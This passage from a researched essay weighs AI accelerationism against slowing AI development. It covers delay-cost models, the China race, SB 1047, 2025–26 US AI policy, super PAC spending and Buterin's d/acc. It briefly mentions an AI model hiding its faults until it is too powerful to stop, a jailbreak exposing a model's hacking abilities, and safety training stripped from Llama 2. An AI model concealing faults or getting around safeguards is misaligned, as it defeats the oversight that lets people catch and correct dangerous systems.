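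A defender of Mechanize can reply that countries gave up weapons they had little use for, while AI that does most work would be worth trillions of dollars a year. Nobody has permanently renounced a technology that valuable. This is a strong argument against expecting a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few years. It also creates a problem for Mechanize, because the company's work brings the benefits no closer if nobody can change when automation arrives, and if the company can speed it up, other people can delay it.

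### If America slows down, does China win?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of the argument about China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first could gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and that a Chinese victory would threaten freedom everywhere. A small lead could be enough, because AI systems that do AI research would quickly widen it.

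Faster, please! notes that Aschenbrenner warns that racing through such rapid progress would be extremely dangerous. He does not conclude that American companies should simply go faster, and he wants much better security so that Chinese spies cannot steal the leading models. A country that is ahead can also use part of its lead to work on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses estimates by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. These estimates put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and suggest that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

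Gan, an economist, modelled how much a delay might improve safety. The model covers the period between the first AI that can do all software engineering and the first that beats top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control. Gan then limits the risk to roughly 1 per cent a month and the delay to 12 months. To meet the risk limit, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which takes 5.8 halvings of the danger. If the whole laboratory worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. With the maximum delay, the whole period lasts 30 months.

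The laboratory can do this work first because its supply of chips keeps growing. If its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original timetable with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is less productive than in Gan's central case, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. But if it is only half as productive as in that case, no plan can keep to both limits. Gan's inputs are judgements rather than measurements, so the model is better evidence of which factors affect the answer than of the answer itself.

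The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. An uncontrollable AI would be just as dangerous to Americans even if an American company built it. Suppose a year's delay makes China 20 percentage points more likely to lead, and a Chinese lead would be a quarter as bad as extinction. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 5 points. Someone who thinks the total risk is 2 per cent will want to race, while someone who thinks it is 30 per cent may not.

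The China argument also fits badly with support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American company that publishes its best model gives it to Chinese laboratories too. Andreessen's side can answer that Chinese companies publish theirs anyway, and that it is better for the world to build on American ones. If so, the United States has less of a lead to protect.

### How many lives would a year's delay cost?

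Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder is the accelerationists' most serious moral argument, and simple arithmetic can test it. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76 per cent. Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people alive today count. About 62 million people would then die during a one-year delay, but the delay would still save lives on balance if the extra safety work cut the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.76 percentage points.

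For example, if the risk fell from 10 to 9 per cent, the delay would prevent 82 million deaths on average and cost 62 million. (The exact threshold is a little lower, about 0.69 points in this example, because people who die during the year can't also die in the catastrophe.)

The threshold falls if AI achieves less or if more people count.

| What AI would do, and who counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in risk needed |
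|---|---|---|
| End all deaths; only people now alive | 62 million lives | 0.76 points |
| Prevent half of deaths; only people now alive | 31 million lives | 0.38 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths; only people now alive | 6.2 million lives | 0.08 points |
| End all deaths; ten future people count for every person now alive | 62 million lives, with 90.2 billion at stake | 0.07 points |

Counting years of life rather than deaths also changes the result. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone ten more, a year's delay would mean 62 million people lose ten years each, or 620 million years in total. In an extinction, 8.2 billion people would lose 50 years each, or 410 billion years. The delay would therefore save more years than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points.

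Accelerationists can raise the threshold again by pointing to other dangers. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a roughly 0.1 per cent risk each year of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered plagues and other causes apart from AI. If superintelligence would remove that risk, a year's delay would have to reduce the danger from AI by about 0.86 percentage points to be justified, including 0.1 points to offset the other risks. Those 0.1 points would be needed however many future generations were counted, because the other catastrophes would destroy their future too.

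Whether a year of safety work could achieve such a reduction depends partly on how large the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent, researchers would have to remove about a twenty-sixth of it to cut it by the original threshold of 0.76 points, but if it is 1 per cent, they would have to remove about three-quarters. People who think the danger is tiny therefore have a consistent reason to hurry, though the median estimates in the AI Impacts survey are larger, at 5 or 10 per cent.

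### Bostrom's two answers

In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still ranked safety far above speed, because he thought reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that estimate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

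This applies if future people count as much as those alive today. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that someone who cares mainly about people now alive should put more weight on speed, since those people may die before the benefits arrive. In his 2026 paper, he works out what follows from that narrower concern, so he is not simply reversing his earlier view.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die without it. He first compares launching it now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would live another 1,400 if all goes well, which is the life expectancy of someone who always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, so it does for any risk below about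 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The figure of 97 per cent says nothing in favour of launching this year rather than next, because it assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1 / r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if people launch today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. It produces these delays:

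| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 2% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is often pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could backfire. People might refuse to pause again when it mattered if the first pause came too early, and AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards if chips and methods had kept improving in the meantime.

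The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this position abhorrent. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. And he thinks nobody should gamble with everyone's lives this way without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. An accelerationist could reply that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay. Bostrom himself notes that old and sick people have more to gain from speed than the young and healthy. But this disagreement is a reason to let the public decide rather than a few companies.

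Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström replies that readers will use it to argue for haste anyway. One defence of the paper in the LessWrong discussion is that it examines a single moral view, which could form part of a more complex one. Read that way, the paper is useful, and it supports a well-timed pause better than unrestricted speed.

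### Jones on wealth and extinction

Bostrom's results depend mostly on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for greater wealth. In his main model, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but carries a one-time risk at the start of killing everyone.

How much risk society should accept depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. At a value of 1, each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, and Jones finds that society should accept a risk of about one in three. At 2, the gains from wealth shrink so fast that even infinite income would make life only a sixth better than it is for an average American today. The acceptable risk then falls to 4.9 per cent, and at 3 it is 1.9 per cent. Immediate infinite wealth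 would raise these two figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent.

Longer lives do not lose their value in this way. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent at a risk aversion of 2 and 26.5 per cent at 3. The case for taking large risks therefore depends almost entirely on medical advances, where AI has achieved little so far, rather than on the abundance that company heads promise.

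Without medical gains, giving the future more weight makes people in this model more cautious, because they have more to lose. With medical gains and instant infinite wealth, it raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But this calculation compares using AI with never using it. If people could wait for safer AI, later generations would still get the longer lives. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for pauses, and in a corrected version of his code, some pausing was best in certain cases.

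### Is it safer to get through danger quickly?

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster progress can reduce the risk of extinction. Faster, please! compares this to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a faster climber spends less time on each one. Richer societies can also afford to spend more on safety, just as countries cleaned up their air after they grew wealthy.

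Whether caution is more dangerous than speed depends on whether the risk comes from the time spent living with unsafe AI or from the release of each new model. Suppose AI development takes ten steps, each producing a new model. If living with unsafe AI carries a 1 per cent risk each year, finishing in five years instead of 20 reduces the total risk from about 18 to 5 per cent. If each new and untested model carries a 1 per cent risk, the total is about 10 per cent at any speed. Going slower would be safer only if researchers used the extra time to make each step less dangerous.

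AI probably involves both dangers. Terrorists could misuse existing models while defences remain weak, which is a reason to improve defences quickly. Loss of control is more likely to come from a new model with abilities nobody has seen before, and building that model sooner does not make it safer.

### What repair after failure can and cannot correct

Accelerationists' safety policy is to release AI widely and fix problems as they appear. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported Andreessen's proposal that companies should be free to build AI fast and aggressively. Andreessen also wants startups to compete with them on equal terms, open-weight models to spread freely, and governments to use AI to defend against its misuse. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the general reason for this approach decades ago. Nobody can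 foresee every danger, so a society that waits for certainty will do nothing, while a rich and inventive one can deal with problems as they arise.

Learning from failure works well when people notice the failure, survive it and can undo it. Most of AI's everyday faults meet these conditions, including false answers, biased decisions and OpenAI's flattering chatbot. Open-weight models help because outside researchers can examine them and find faults that the developer missed. Even the break-ins of 2026 were partly correctable, since the companies could find out what had happened and change their tests.

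Fixing problems after they appear would fail if a model hid its faults until it was too powerful to stop, if someone used AI to start a pandemic, or if a government or company used AI to make itself impossible to remove. In the last case, people might notice the problem and survive it, but they would have lost the means to correct it. More competition between developers would not help after any of these events.

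Another weakness of open-weight models is that a developer cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. If a developer later found that a published model could help people make biological weapons, the developer could release a safer version, but anyone who wanted the weapons would keep the old one.

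Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents, but this required the ability to withdraw unsafe aircraft from service. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. The British government grounded every Comet, which it could do because it knew where they all were. Investigators then traced the cause to metal fatigue, and engineers designed stronger aircraft. Nobody can withdraw an AI model that thousands of people have copied, so a test before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous one.

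## How have these beliefs shaped AI regulation in the United States?

Accelerationists influenced American policy most between 2024 and the end of 2025. They helped defeat California's first major AI safety bill and elect a president who repealed his predecessor's AI rules. But they could not stop states from passing their own AI laws, and in 2026 the administration they had supported began deciding which AI models companies could release.

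### The campaign against SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI from causing catastrophes such as large cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. They would also have needed a way to switch off any model they directly controlled. The final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

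The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* also describes a letter from startups, organised by Garry Tan's firm Y Combinator, which warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* warned, more accurately, that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to a new state agency could go to jail for perjury. Perjury means lying deliberately, so an honest mistake would not have counted. Legislators later replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one.

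The opponents had a better argument about open-weight models. Fortune (2024) reports a16z's claim that the bill would stifle open-source AI. Developers cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it, so companies might stop publishing their models for fear of liability.

Investors often say that safety rules protect large companies from startups. Yet The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI did too. Their opposition suggests they did not expect the bill to shield them from competition. A defender of a16z could answer that a large company may dislike the cost of a rule but still bear it more easily than a small rival would. That is true of many rules, but few startups could spend $100 million on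 training one model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his main objection was that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security". Accelerationists had asked for the veto, but his reasoning supports wider rules rather than none. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

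### Little Tech and the choice of Trump

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* in July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. "Little Tech" is their name for startups. They argue that large companies use their political connections to obtain rules that startups cannot afford to follow, which leads to monopoly and stagnation. They promised to support politicians who supported startups, oppose those who opposed startups, and work with those in between, regardless of party.

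They also complained that regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups. Venture capital firms make much of their money from such sales, so on this question Little Tech's investors wanted the same thing as Big Tech. Andreessen had also sat on Meta's board for years.

Later that month the two men endorsed Donald Trump. They explained why on a podcast, which *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes at length. On AI, they wanted Trump to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Horowitz said that rules should wait until a problem appeared, and compared regulating AI in advance to banning cars because someone might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. He also approved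 of Trump's view that AI was "very scary" but that the United States had to beat China to it.

Much of the podcast was about access. Horowitz said that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Trump had met them for a three-hour dinner. Masnick concludes that they had wanted access and power all along. The podcast does show how much they resented being ignored, but anyone who wants to change a policy needs meetings, so it doesn't show whether access and power mattered more to them than policy.

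They got the repeal on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office.

### Accelerationists in government

Trump made the investor David Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Sacks had been warning since 2023 that leading AI companies would push for rules only they could follow. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, had told a congressional hearing in July 2024 that premature rules would entrench the technology giants.

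In February 2025 Vance took this message to an international AI summit in Paris, where he told leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that governments should be suspicious when a large company asked for safety rules. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The speech changed no law, but it showed American companies and foreign governments that Washington would not lead any effort to restrain AI.

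The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan included fewer federal rules, faster permits for data centres and power lines, and support for open-weight models, all of which accelerationists had asked for. It also included several measures that safety researchers wanted, such as government tests of leading models for threats to national security, research into how to understand and control AI, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic voiced support for the plan. Most of the plan's recommendations were instructions to federal agencies, so they left the states free to regulate.

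### The fight over state laws

Accelerationists therefore wanted *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Their best argument is that a startup selling software nationwide should not have to hire lawyers for 50 sets of rules. That is a good reason for one national standard, but Leicht observes in *Failing the Future* that they first sought "empty" preemption, a ban on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them.

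In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some of the firmest opponents were Republicans who wanted their states to be able to protect children and musicians from AI products. An attempt to add a ban to a defence bill failed that December.

Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order could only discourage states or start court cases. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as a challenge to voters in both Democratic and Republican states, from California to South Dakota.

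States kept legislating, and by September 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted safety laws for frontier models. The laws' sponsors published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). Leicht had called the contest a draw in the spring, because there was no ban on state laws but no substantive regulation either. With three state laws now in force or on the way, it looks more like a narrow defeat for accelerationists. They kept the rules light, however, since the California and New York laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents.

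Leicht is sympathetic to faster AI progress, but he thinks this strategy will fail. He argues that people who insist no law is needed cannot also propose a good one, so when the public demands regulation, politicians will use ideas from the accelerationists' opponents. He advises accelerationists to accept some outside oversight and help for workers now, so that moderate politicians have something to defend in the 2028 election. Accelerationists could reply that AI advances so quickly that even two years without federal rules would help their cause a great deal.

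### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Accelerationists used it to seek from Congress what they had failed to win in 2025. It began in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million and supported light regulation under a single national law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who pushed for them. The plan followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund whose spending in 2024 made many politicians afraid to oppose that industry.

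Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its allied groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in official filings. The larger figure includes nonprofit groups, which do not have to report all their income to election officials. By November 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given another $25 million.

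The fund chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Public First is a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has received money from Anthropic. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the result was unlikely to frighten other candidates away from the issue.

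Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports three early primary wins elsewhere for Leading the Future, all by Republicans in safe seats. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates the fund supported had won their primaries. This success rate is weak evidence of the money's influence, because a fund can improve its record by choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

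| Contest in 2026 | Whom Leading the Future's network backed or opposed | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 8th District, Republican primary | Backed Jessica Steinmann | $0.5 million | Won |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Opposed Alex Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost to another supporter of AI safety |
| South Carolina, Senate | Backed Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million, including an allied fund | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
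| Montana 1st District, House | Backed Aaron Flint (Republican) | $0.6 million | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida 25th District, House | Backed Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.3 million | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

By the autumn, Leading the Future was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Ron Conway, a Democratic investor, regretted helping to fund it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then, Leading the Future had turned mostly to safe seats. It even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

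In the November elections, Graham's opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to the same article. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

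Supporters of faster AI development were also outspent. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the director of the Higher Ground Institute, reports that their super PACs spent $27.9 million, compared with $44.4 million by super PACs that favored stronger rules. Much of the money on both sides came from people who build or fund AI, so these elections were partly a contest between two groups within the industry.

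Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which makes it hard to tell how much AI affected the results. Gage notes that the Democrats Public First backed won while the Republicans it backed mostly lost, although the network supported both for the same reasons. In Florida, Moskowitz won even though Public First spent about three times as much on his Republican opponent as Leading the Future spent on him. Party therefore predicted the winners better than AI policy did. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

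The elections matter for AI policy regardless of what decided them. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Trump would have to sign it, which Hashim thinks is possible but far from certain.

### The alliance splits

The first open break between accelerationists and the administration came in June 2026. Trump had signed an order that month for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to switch them off for everyone, including Americans.

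The immediate cause of the controls was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that could have given Fable's users access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Dario Amodei had refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. More than 100 independent security experts then signed a letter opposing the controls. They argued that other models already had the same abilities and that defenders needed such tools to find weaknesses in their own software. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos after two weeks and lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

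In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Sacks, who had left his post as czar but still sat on government advisory committees, objected in public. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes him saying that Trump had promised to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said AI has progressed rapidly because companies constantly overtake one another, which government delays would interrupt.

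Others objected more to how the government had acted than to oversight itself. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice, whatever the June order said. After accelerationists had spent two years opposing laws with published requirements, officials could now stop a release without publishing any.

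Andreessen and Horowitz had helped elect Trump partly to stop the federal government from restraining AI models. Masnick wrote on 29 June that he had heard only "crickets" from them. They may have complained in private, which might have been the most effective way to influence Trump. But they had loudly and publicly attacked Biden's order, which had never taken a model off the market.

### "A DMV for AI"

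In August Sacks also criticized the plan for outside testing that Amodei had proposed in June. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state Departments of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with long queues. Kahn reports that Sacks argued that models would wait in line for approval, that China would not accept the same limits, and that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow. Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize".

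The fear of queues is reasonable, but the length of any delay depends on how the testing is designed. A regulator that tested only the most powerful models would have perhaps a few dozen to examine each year, whereas a DMV serves millions of drivers. If a company finished a new model every two months and each test took 30 days, customers would receive every model a month late, but the company could develop the next one during the test and would release just as many. A test with no deadline would be much worse, because models could become obsolete before testing finished.

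In response to the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it supports exempt firms with low revenue or small training budgets. These exemptions protect startups that build products on other companies' models, but a startup that hopes to overtake Anthropic would lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival.

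Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though the city inspects them all. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but San Francisco's restaurants do not compete with restaurants in China, whereas American AI companies do compete with Chinese ones. Kahn adds, more convincingly, that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

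### The September accord

Trump at first seemed to side with Sacks. In mid-September, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development and a federal law, he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts this statement with a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

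Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A government body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and asked for a report on AI's hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks.

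Accelerationists could be content that the accord is not a law, creates no licence and leaves startups alone. But it addresses the safety of the most powerful models, a concern Vance had dismissed in Paris as hand-wringing. It also resembles the voluntary promises Biden obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, which included outside testing of their models. The new auditors may have more effect than those promises did, because the companies learned in June that the government can make a model unavailable overnight.

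### Ideology, profit, China or party?

These motives usually lead to the same position. An investor who believed that markets should guide AI, owned shares in AI companies, feared China and supported Trump had four reasons to oppose SB 1047. Cases where the motives conflict are more informative.

Sacks's protest in June is the best evidence of sincere belief. He criticised a president he had served, and he did so over restrictions that had hit Anthropic, a company he had repeatedly attacked, first and hardest. However, Axios reported the protest only after the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay its model, so the protest does not show that he would have defended Anthropic alone. Sacks also had his own interests. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives of his venture capital firm were directors of Innovation Council Action, a political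 group.

Rivalry with China explains less of US AI policy than accelerationists' speeches suggest. While Sacks was czar, the administration let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Sacks defended this by arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that the United States wins if the world runs on its technology. The strategy is coherent, but someone whose main aim was to keep China behind would hesitate to sell it the scarcest input for AI, and the policy served Nvidia's shareholders much more clearly than it served that aim.

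Party politics and personal loyalty affected how the government treated each company. Anthropic's Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, hired former Biden officials and refused to flatter Trump. OpenAI's Brockman became the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. In June, Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. But OpenAI still had to limit its release despite Brockman's donations, so officials probably did have real concerns about hacking. The investors seem to have supported parties mostly as a means to their own goals. Horowitz said in October 2024 that he would donate to groups supporting Harris as well.

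Commercial interest fits the widest range of cases, including the push to let companies buy startups and the spending on safe seats, where a donation earns goodwill but doesn't change the result. But it cannot explain everything, since investors who cared only about money might have welcomed modest federal rules in 2025. Those rules would have reassured customers and replaced the state laws the investors disliked.

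Accelerationists kept to free-market principles most consistently when doing so required no sacrifice. They opposed safety rules from a Democratic legislature in California and a Democratic president, and defended everyone's freedom to publish open-weight models. They departed from those principles more often when their own side held power. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, 15 per cent in a deal of August 2025 and 25 per cent in another that December. Guillaume Verdon's company, Extropic, welcomed the prospect of money from the Commerce Department. People who quote Friedrich Hayek on the value of local knowledge and experiment also asked the federal government to bar the 50 states from trying their own AI laws.

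## Can someone who believes in AI progress favour steering it or slowing it?

People who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty can still want to steer or slow it if they think the benefits depend on developing it safely. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2023 that techno-optimists should care which technologies arrive first. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies went further and called for slower progress on the most powerful models, without giving up their hopes for AI. Other optimists, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, opposed them.

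### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin explained his view in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a 10,000-word response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it did harm. But he feared that superintelligence might destroy humanity or permanently take away people's control over their future. He also distrusted most plans to prevent this. Unchained quotes his complaint that both accelerationists and their opponents favoured "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

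Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes four kinds of defence. Biological defences include air filters, tests for viruses in sewage, and vaccines that any modern medical centre could make. Cyber-defences include secure hardware and software that a computer has proved correct. Information defences help people judge what is true, such as Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to misleading posts. Physical defences make people harder to harm or cut off, for example by giving a town its own solar panels and batteries.

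To show how such defences could work together, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months without anyone having to order a lockdown. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. An example with invented numbers shows why both measures matter. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others. If precautions alone prevent 60 per cent of infections, each person still infects two, and the disease spreads. If filters have already reduced the five to two, the same precautions reduce the two to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks.

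Buterin prefers defence because he thinks free societies depend on it. Where attacking is easy, people live in constant danger or accept a powerful protector, who may never give the power back. He prefers decentralisation because authorities can themselves be dangerous. One of his examples is that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He rejects a general slowdown of technology, partly because anyone who cheated would get ahead, although he accepts that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far.

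People who work on AI safety made the objection that Buterin found most convincing. They said d/acc would be a good plan if powerful AI were 50 years away. But if AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later, they argued, nobody could finish the defences in time, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous technologies.

Buterin's main answer was legal liability. He would place much of it on users, because they decide what an AI system does and, if liable, would demand systems that do only what they ask. Since some users could not pay for the damage from a disaster, he would also hold developers and companies that run AI services responsible. He even suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This last rule would give every company and laboratory a strong reason to improve its security, but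 it would also punish victims of hacking, some of whom could not have defended themselves.

If liability was not enough, Buterin wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three digital signatures every week, each from a different international body. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no country could exempt its own army. If computing power doubles every six months, a 90 per cent cut would return the world to its level about 20 months earlier, and a 99 per cent cut to its level about 40 months earlier. AI would still be more capable than it was then, because developers would keep their better methods. Buterin called both proposals temporary, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now.

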